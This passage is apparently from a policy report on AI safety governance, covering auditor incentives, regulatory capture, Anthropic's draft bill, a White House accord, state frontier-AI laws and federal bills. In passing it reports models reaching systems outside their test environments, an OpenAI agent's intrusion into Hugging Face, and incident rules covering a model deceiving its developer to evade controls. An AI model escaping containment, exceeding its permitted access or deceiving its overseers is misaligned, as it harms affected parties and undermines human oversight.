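Inspection also depends on who chooses and pays the inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where the law required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy. Auditors under the old system often reported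 pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

### How to prove capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how they get the public to accept it. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers liked them because they closed the legal competition for a day each week. Politicians could please both groups while publicly mentioning only the Baptists' support.

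A rule that bootleggers support can still be good, since a Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness whoever profits from it. Yandle's account is more useful for examining a rule's details. In 1977, for example, Congress in effect made new coal power stations install expensive equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have served environmentalists just as well, but power stations could have met it by buying cleaner western coal, so producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States needed the equipment rule.

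In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's scheme to AI, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives seeking protection from competition as the bootleggers. The scheme also fits opponents of regulation. Some sincerely believe that rules will delay medical discoveries, and their allies include investors who would save money without rules.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars were too quick to allege capture when an industry benefited from a rule. Their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) sets a higher standard. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

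A dispute over American building standards shows what such proof can look like. In 1980, after a technical panel of the National Fire Protection Association approved plastic pipes for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The members rejected plastic by 394 to 390. The panel's approval was a reasonable measure of the public interest, the vote went against it, and the recruiting showed that the steel companies both intended and caused that result. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the companies could be liable under competition law.

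Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than if the rule didn't exist, from weak capture, which only reduces the good that a rule does. Strong capture may call for repealing the rule, whereas weak capture calls for repairing it. They add that industries can capture a regulator to loosen rules as well as to keep out competitors. Critics have accused AI companies of both.

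### Do safety rules serve the leading laboratories?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. The same suspicion later affected reactions to the laboratories' calls for a slower pace. Safety rules can burden small companies more than large ones, because the rules often have fixed costs. A $10 million audit would take 0.02 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10 percent at one with sales of $100 million.

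California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, is a poor example of this. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models, so most start-ups are exempt. Anthropic lobbied for the law, but Sacks would also need to show that it moved policy away from the public interest and towards Anthropic's.

The leading laboratories also did not act as though safety rules served them all. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm were early funders of Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. But Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill to put outside evaluators inside laboratories.

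The charge of capture is therefore unproven for existing rules, but it could be right about a future one. A cap on every company's rate of progress would tend to preserve the current ranking, and so would a licence that only companies with large legal departments could obtain. Evidence of capture would include an internal estimate of what a proposed rule would cost rivals, or an amendment that a laboratory requested and that burdened small companies without improving safety.

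### Anthropic's draft bill

A year after Sacks's accusation, safety advocates made the opposite one, that Anthropic was proposing a rule too weak to restrain it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

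Outside evaluators would register with the department, check the laboratories' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves without meeting any standard or obtaining a licence, which the FRONTIER Act would require. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Gujarat experiment supports this worry, because auditors there were inaccurate when the factories chose and paid them.

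Blocking a model would be difficult even if it did badly in an evaluation. Hashim reports that the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In May 2025, all Anthropic could say about biological risk was "we can't rule it out". A court could easily decide that such a statement didn't establish an imminent risk.

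The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does think, though, that the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research.

Anthropic first defended the draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, then gave a longer reply. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and disputes that reply. Cimino said that the draft translated ideas Anthropic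 had already published, that the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices, and that it left out some things Anthropic wanted.

Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law. Cimino conceded less on blocking models, saying that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Cimino added that the bill would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. The draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model, so the revised text needs to state that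 exception plainly.

Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to withdraw a model first and argue in court afterwards. The government had already done something similar to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, without a proper procedure. That episode gives Anthropic both an honest and a selfish reason to want a court involved, and either would lead to much the same clause.

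By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the bill is at most an attempt at capture, because Congress hasn't passed it. Anthropic clearly acted, since it wrote the text and took it to lawmakers. Whether the text moves policy away from the public interest depends on what it is compared with. It is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators and on blocking models. Compared with having no federal law, it would add compulsory outside evaluation but remove some powers that states have or might soon use. If Hashim is right that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and if this outweighs the new evaluations, passing it would be strong capture. If Anthropic fixes the section on states but keeps the self-certified evaluators, passing the bill would be better described as weak capture.

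The episode also shows the value of publishing drafts. Anthropic had been promoting the ideas since June, but it made no promise to rewrite the bill until critics could read the wording.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that each developer should have four layers of protection:

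- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and preventing it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts.

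The plan has some of INPO's strengths. An outsider inspects, and the results go to directors who can dismiss the chief executive, which is how INPO finally got changes at Peach Bottom. But the plan's wording commits the companies to little. The six companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the one thing they said they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. Connor Martin, who used to help run the US government committee that negotiates security agreements with foreign investors, applies its tests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Such agreements must be effective, verifiable and possible to monitor and enforce, and Martin notes that no one could prove a breach of the statement about the four layers.

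The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to then. The last column gives the least a company could do to meet each deadline.

| Deadline | Commitment | Minimum that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Give existing staff a new title |
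| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract with a firm of its choice |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | Publish a slow one |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Write undemanding standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Try to arrange a meeting |

These dates are an improvement, because in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, and a company could hire one in December that reports a year later. The commitment on board committees is even weaker, because the companies "will aim to" have them meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

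Neither the companies nor the White House announced a penalty for missing a deadline. LaCasse reports that the consequences, if there are any, are unknown. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission. That omission matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive the public. It would have a stronger case against a company that announced an audit and never held one than against a company that only said it "should" hold one.

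Expulsion would mean little, because a company would lose only its share of the publicity. Signing does not reduce insurance costs or give access to government contracts. The government could change this by buying AI systems only from companies whose auditors had reported.

The regulator behind the accord is also uncertain. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. Unless the White House extends that period, it will end about two weeks after the last deadline. The Commerce Department has a centre that could take over the checking, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says that its officials now report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. The Nuclear Regulatory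 Commission could frighten operators because it could close their plants, but nobody has given the task force comparable power over laboratories.

Like nuclear operators, the companies have some reason to care about their rivals' mistakes, because one company's accident can affect them all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. One of these, an OpenAI model's intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, led to demands for industry-wide rules. But a laboratory can also win customers when a rival has an accident, and it may lose customers if it slows down to prevent an accident of its own. Martin doubts that the companies will move money and computing power towards safety until safety failures hurt them more than falling behind does.

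The accord's supporters see it as a first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive move towards self-regulation but says important questions remain. Zuckerberg also described it as a start, and the text leaves open the possibility that the measures could become law. The December deadlines support this view, since they came only nine weeks after the signing. Responsible Care also became stricter, but it took more than a decade for the American association to begin requiring outside certification, in the 2000s.

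Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Liability could fill some of the gaps in the accord. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion, and if a court awarded large damages, every signatory would have a financial reason to want its own audit to be thorough.

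### Demis Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to create one.

FINRA is a private organisation whose power comes from the state. American law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body with the same powers and oversight would be stronger than INPO. Three laboratories can't create one by agreement, because only Congress could make membership compulsory or give an agency authority over the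 body.

A voluntary version would need penalties from another source: insurers could refuse to cover untested models, or large customers could refuse to buy them. Without such penalties, a laboratory that failed a test could leave the body and release its model anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen wants measurement standards, a way to report failed tests to the people they affect, a duty to fix what testers find, and clear responsibility for each task, so that testing doesn't become "a checkbox exercise".

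Even FINRA's powers don't guarantee good inspections. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage many times without uncovering the largest known investment fraud. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to investigate further.

Capture is a greater danger for this body than for the accord, because its decisions could keep a competitor's product off the market. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the tests, they could choose ones their own models already passed, or demand security arrangements that only a very large company could afford. They might do so without bad intentions, since people tend to regard their own methods as the sensible ones. An entrant that failed would have good reason to suspect that its competitors had used the tests to keep it out, as the steel pipe makers did with their standard.

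The founders could reduce this risk by giving people from outside the industry a majority on the board, collecting fees in proportion to revenue, and letting the body rather than the laboratory assign testers. They could also publish each proposed test with every company's comments and votes. A researcher who later suspected capture could then see who asked for which requirement, and check whether models from smaller companies failed it more often without being more dangerous.

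## Turning laboratory practice into law

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois adopted rules built around the safety framework, which began as a voluntary company document. Unlike voluntary pledges, these rules carry fines, but they mostly require what the leading laboratories were already doing. The state laws also leave out the most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

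### The European code and three state laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Legislators left the details of these broad duties to a code of practice because the technology was so new, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes.

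The code appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets set criteria, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

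The American states wrote the framework into statute. All four sets of rules identify the most capable models partly by the number of calculations used to train them.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ calculations, or that the EU designates | Main duties: developers with models above 10²⁶ calculations and over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
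| What they must publish | Framework and model reports go to the AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Framework, and a report on each new model | Framework, and a report on each new model | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
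| Outside checks | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance |
| Maximum fine | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

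The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models. Epoch AI, a research group cited by CSIS, estimates that three models exceeded the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more exceeded only the European one. Companies often keep these figures secret, so the true numbers may be higher. The EU's rules also cover a wider range of dangers, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

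The fines differ far more than the duties. For a laboratory with $50 billion in annual sales, California's maximum fine of $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. California's fine alone is unlikely to make a laboratory delay a valuable product, though a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

All of this is recent, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how such laws would affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves.

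### Which promises became duties

The left-hand column below lists promises that companies made at the White House in 2023 or at the Seoul summit in 2024. The right-hand column is based on the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Voluntary promise | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
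| Set thresholds for severe risk | Describe the thresholds, which the company chooses |
| Protect model weights | Describe the protections |
| Let outsiders test models | Disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| Give public reasons for changing the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Do not develop or release a model whose risks can't be kept tolerable | Nothing |

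California made it mandatory for companies to publish a safety framework but left most of the content to them. The framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so the law can become stricter if industry practices improve, and perhaps weaker if they get worse.

The state also added duties that the Seoul commitments lacked. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. About every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The incidents they must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

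Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, even for a promise the law never required. This makes existing promises stronger, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, about eight weeks after the law took effect. The timing doesn't show that the law was responsible. Anthropic cited the danger of falling behind less careful competitors, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that earlier versions already contained an escape clause. They also note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. A company that divides its promises this way may be able to keep the ambitious ones in a document the attorney general can't enforce.

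None of the three state laws requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. An earlier version of RAISE did, but New York removed that provision from the final text. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill in CSIS's comparison includes that requirement. The EU code comes closest to a duty to pause, because signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, but the AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

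In April 2026, Anthropic decided to give its Mythos model only to selected organisations. CSIS considers the decision consistent with the Seoul commitments but argues that no authority could have compelled it, and that another company might have released the model.

Outside testing changed as it became law. California added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped a similar one. Illinois kept its requirement. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which led to inaccurate reports in the Gujarat pollution study. The auditor also checks whether the company has complied with the law rather than whether its models are safe.

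### Did legislators copy companies or one another?

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic claims that the principles behind its own policy and similar policies helped to inform SB 53, RAISE and the EU code. The company has an interest in taking credit, but Williams and Freund also describe the developers' frameworks as a foundation for all three.

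The laws also contain much that companies did not supply. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of SB 53 to a group of experts Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice, and a California Legislature (2025) analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources. Anthropic published a proposal for lawmakers in 2025, while they were debating the state bills. Legislators can't simply have adopted it, because it was the only one of the nine texts compared by CSIS that lacked security measures.

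The evidence that the states copied one another is much stronger. The Illinois text repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, down to the phrase "theft by false pretense". Two drafters who each drew on company policies independently would hardly have written the same sentence. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the bill as modelled on the California and New York laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

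New York provides the best test, because its legislature first passed a different and stricter version of RAISE in June 2025. After California enacted SB 53, New York brought its final text closer to that law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the two laws as nearly identical, though RAISE has tougher penalties for repeat violations and a shorter reporting deadline. If New York had been following the companies' frameworks, it would have had no reason to switch to California's wording.

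The European code was finished before SB 53, so copying among states does not explain it. CSIS attributes the similarity between European and American rules to "coevolution", in which the same experts, campaigners and companies took part in several processes at once. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the California expert report. Some Illinois legislators also took the European rules into account, since a separate Illinois bill would have accepted a safety protocol from any developer that agreed to be bound by those rules.

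Most likely, companies and their advisers developed the framework, European officials and California legislators adapted it with help from overlapping groups, and New York and Illinois copied California. The three state laws are therefore much weaker evidence that frameworks work than three independent decisions would be.

### Do voluntary commitments weaken demand for law?

A voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass by showing that compliance is affordable, but it can also make the law seem unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the second possibility on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules.

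In Malhotra (2019), participants first stated how much they supported a strict regulation, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about companies regulating themselves and answered again. The voluntary programme was either deep (containers made of 70 percent recycled material) or shallow (30 percent), and either broad (every company took part) or narrow (half did).

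Even modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the number of companies that joined mattered more than how much the programme required of them. In simulated political contests, the side that wanted regulation won 68 percent of the time when companies did nothing, 16 percent when all companies joined a shallow programme, and 4 percent when all joined a deep one. An industry could therefore avoid most of the pressure for regulation if every company joined a weak programme.

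By contrast, two experiments in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) found that announcing changes in corporate practice, on subjects such as cage-free eggs, can increase public support for making those changes compulsory, though the effect depended on people's politics. The results may differ because the packaging study asked about a ban much stricter than the voluntary programme, while these experiments asked about a law requiring what companies had already begun to do. Together, the results suggest that a voluntary commitment increases public support for a law that matches it and reduces support for a stricter one.

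The American record on AI fits that pattern. Sixteen companies had already promised at Seoul to publish frameworks when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed much heavier duties, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires publication. The finding that not all developers reported adequately also fits Malhotra and colleagues' emphasis on breadth, since incomplete participation gave legislators a reason to act.

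The veto is weak evidence that voluntary promises defeated SB 1047. Newsom did not argue in his veto message that such promises were sufficient, and he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 also covers only very large models, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue, so that objection can't fully explain why he signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more. Several large companies had also lobbied directly against SB 1047, which could have led to the veto even if nobody had made a promise at Seoul.

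Voluntary commitments may also delay a law without preventing it. In Egorov and Harstad's mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator (*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, 2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. California's first framework law took effect more than two years after Anthropic published its policy. Nobody can tell how much of that time was due to the voluntary policies, because legislators also needed to learn what to require.

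Surveys suggest that the public is not convinced by self-regulation. In an experiment in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority, though Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation. Evidence is mixed on whether people who trust AI companies are less supportive of regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that they generally were, while the seven-country study found no significant link. A researcher could test directly whether safety frameworks affect public support for a law by repeating the packaging experiment with them, varying how many laboratories have one and whether the proposed law requires publication or creates a power to block models.

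### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 its allies in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, but Congress dropped it. That December Trump ordered his administration to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, and set out ways to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override what it called cumbersome state ones.

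An executive order can't repeal a state law. A court could strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but companies have to comply until a court or Congress acts. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. California can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as its own, so companies would not have to submit duplicate reports under a national law.

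State laws on advanced models are similar, which weakens the administration's main argument that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. A laboratory that met Illinois's audit requirement and the 72-hour deadline would satisfy most of California's and New York's requirements. CSIS therefore sees the state laws as a possible model for a federal one.

### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

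On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies would then design a framework under which a developer could ask whether an unreleased model met the test's threshold and give the government early access. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that an earlier draft set the review period at 90 days, but the signed version cut it to 30.

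The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security argued that the administration had no choice, because courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme that no statute authorised.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, and issued a directive that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that both models returned on 1 July. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls this a poor fit for an AI model, since the answers a foreigner might one day receive don't exist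 yet, and the department had previously said that potential access is not a release. In May 2025 the department had also rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access under pressure from the administration, and that the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

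Observers disagreed about how these events related to the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the events confirmed the foundation's earlier prediction that the order would create an involuntary licensing system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, accepted that the order ruled out licensing but said a good compulsory system would need the order's government test. The action against Anthropic rested on export law, so it shows that the government had another way to punish a company whose release it disliked, not that the order itself was compulsory.

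### When a request works as a rule

A company will treat a request as a rule if it expects refusal to cost more than compliance. Suppose a limited release would cost a laboratory $50 million, while a forced withdrawal would cost $500 million. The laboratory should comply if it thinks the chance of a forced withdrawal is above 10 percent, because the expected loss from refusing would then exceed $50 million. The withdrawal of Fable gave every laboratory reason to raise its estimate of the chance of punishment, and OpenAI limited its release two weeks later.

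The government's legal position matters less than the time a challenge would take. Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days, and few lawsuits of this kind finish so quickly, so even a successful challenge would probably have come too late. A laboratory that wants government contracts has another reason to avoid a dispute. In Simmons and colleagues' terms, this pressure is coercion. The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, has no announced penalty.

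A successful request becomes a rule only when other companies expect the same treatment and plan their releases around it. To do that, they need to know roughly what the government will ask, and the administration has made that difficult. In early August it reportedly finished the framework required by the June order but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November 2026 that officials were still refusing to release details.

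There is one good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret. Publishing it could help developers train models to pass it, or show attackers what to look for. That doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can appeal. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the government is treating a company's rivals more leniently. Suspicion of unequal treatment was hard to avoid in June, because the administration had been in a long dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

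Informal control can be faster and stronger than a law. The government restricted two companies' models in one month, while SB 53 took nine months to pass and gives California no power to block any model. But officials can drop an informal rule as quickly as they imposed it, and a company that complied has no statute to cite if a competitor later receives an exemption.

### Bills before Congress

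On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Its section on advanced models followed the state laws but added independent verifiers, an idea that CSIS traces to recent laws in Virginia and Connecticut. In return, the bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

On 23 July they introduced that section as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress. On 21 July, OpenAI had admitted that its agent was responsible for the intrusion into Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that same day on testing models before release. The incident can't have inspired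 the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which came out in June, but it gave Congress a concrete reason to act.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory federal testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their plan for the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before their developers could sell them.

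By 4 December Congress had three major proposals before it, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them:

| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

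All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. California dropped that blocking power between SB 1047 and SB 53, and the proposals would restore it. None would override stronger state laws, which the White House wanted most from a federal bill, so its support may be harder to win.

The MONITOR Act would go furthest towards turning the informal practice of June 2026 into law. Companies would know that they needed approval and could challenge a refusal under a statute, instead of guessing what officials might do. It would also give officials power over every advanced release, including ones they had no safety reason to stop. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth come closest to the pause that laboratories once promised, but only one Republican had backed the draft, and most of its measures would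 start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, laboratories would operate mainly under state law and White House requests until mid-2028.

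## Carrying norms between governments, including the United States and China

American and European laws have little power over a model that a company trains in China and releases for anyone to download for free. A safety norm meant to cover the most capable models therefore has to be adopted in both the United States and China. One such norm is that governments should test advanced models for severe risks before public release, or make sure someone else does. It has spread unevenly since 2023, partly because the two governments have tested for different things and partly because each regards the other as one of the dangers (PBS News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation*, 2026).

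### Four summits

In November 2023 Britain persuaded the United States, China, 25 other countries and the European Union to join it in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. Governments can agree that a risk exists much more easily than they can agree on who should test for it. Two weeks before the signing, China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that China regards the initiative as complementary to Bletchley.

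At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts turned to companies, and sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Singer presents this as a way to build an informal consensus among developers while the American and Chinese governments agreed on little. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. The drafters had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and Singer cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they weren't interested.

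The French hosts called the next meeting in February 2025 an AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration, although Britain had started the series only fifteen months before. Their refusal is weak evidence that either had given up on testing, since both governments still have bodies that test models. Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish safety frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI joined, but neither had published a framework when METR counted ten months later.

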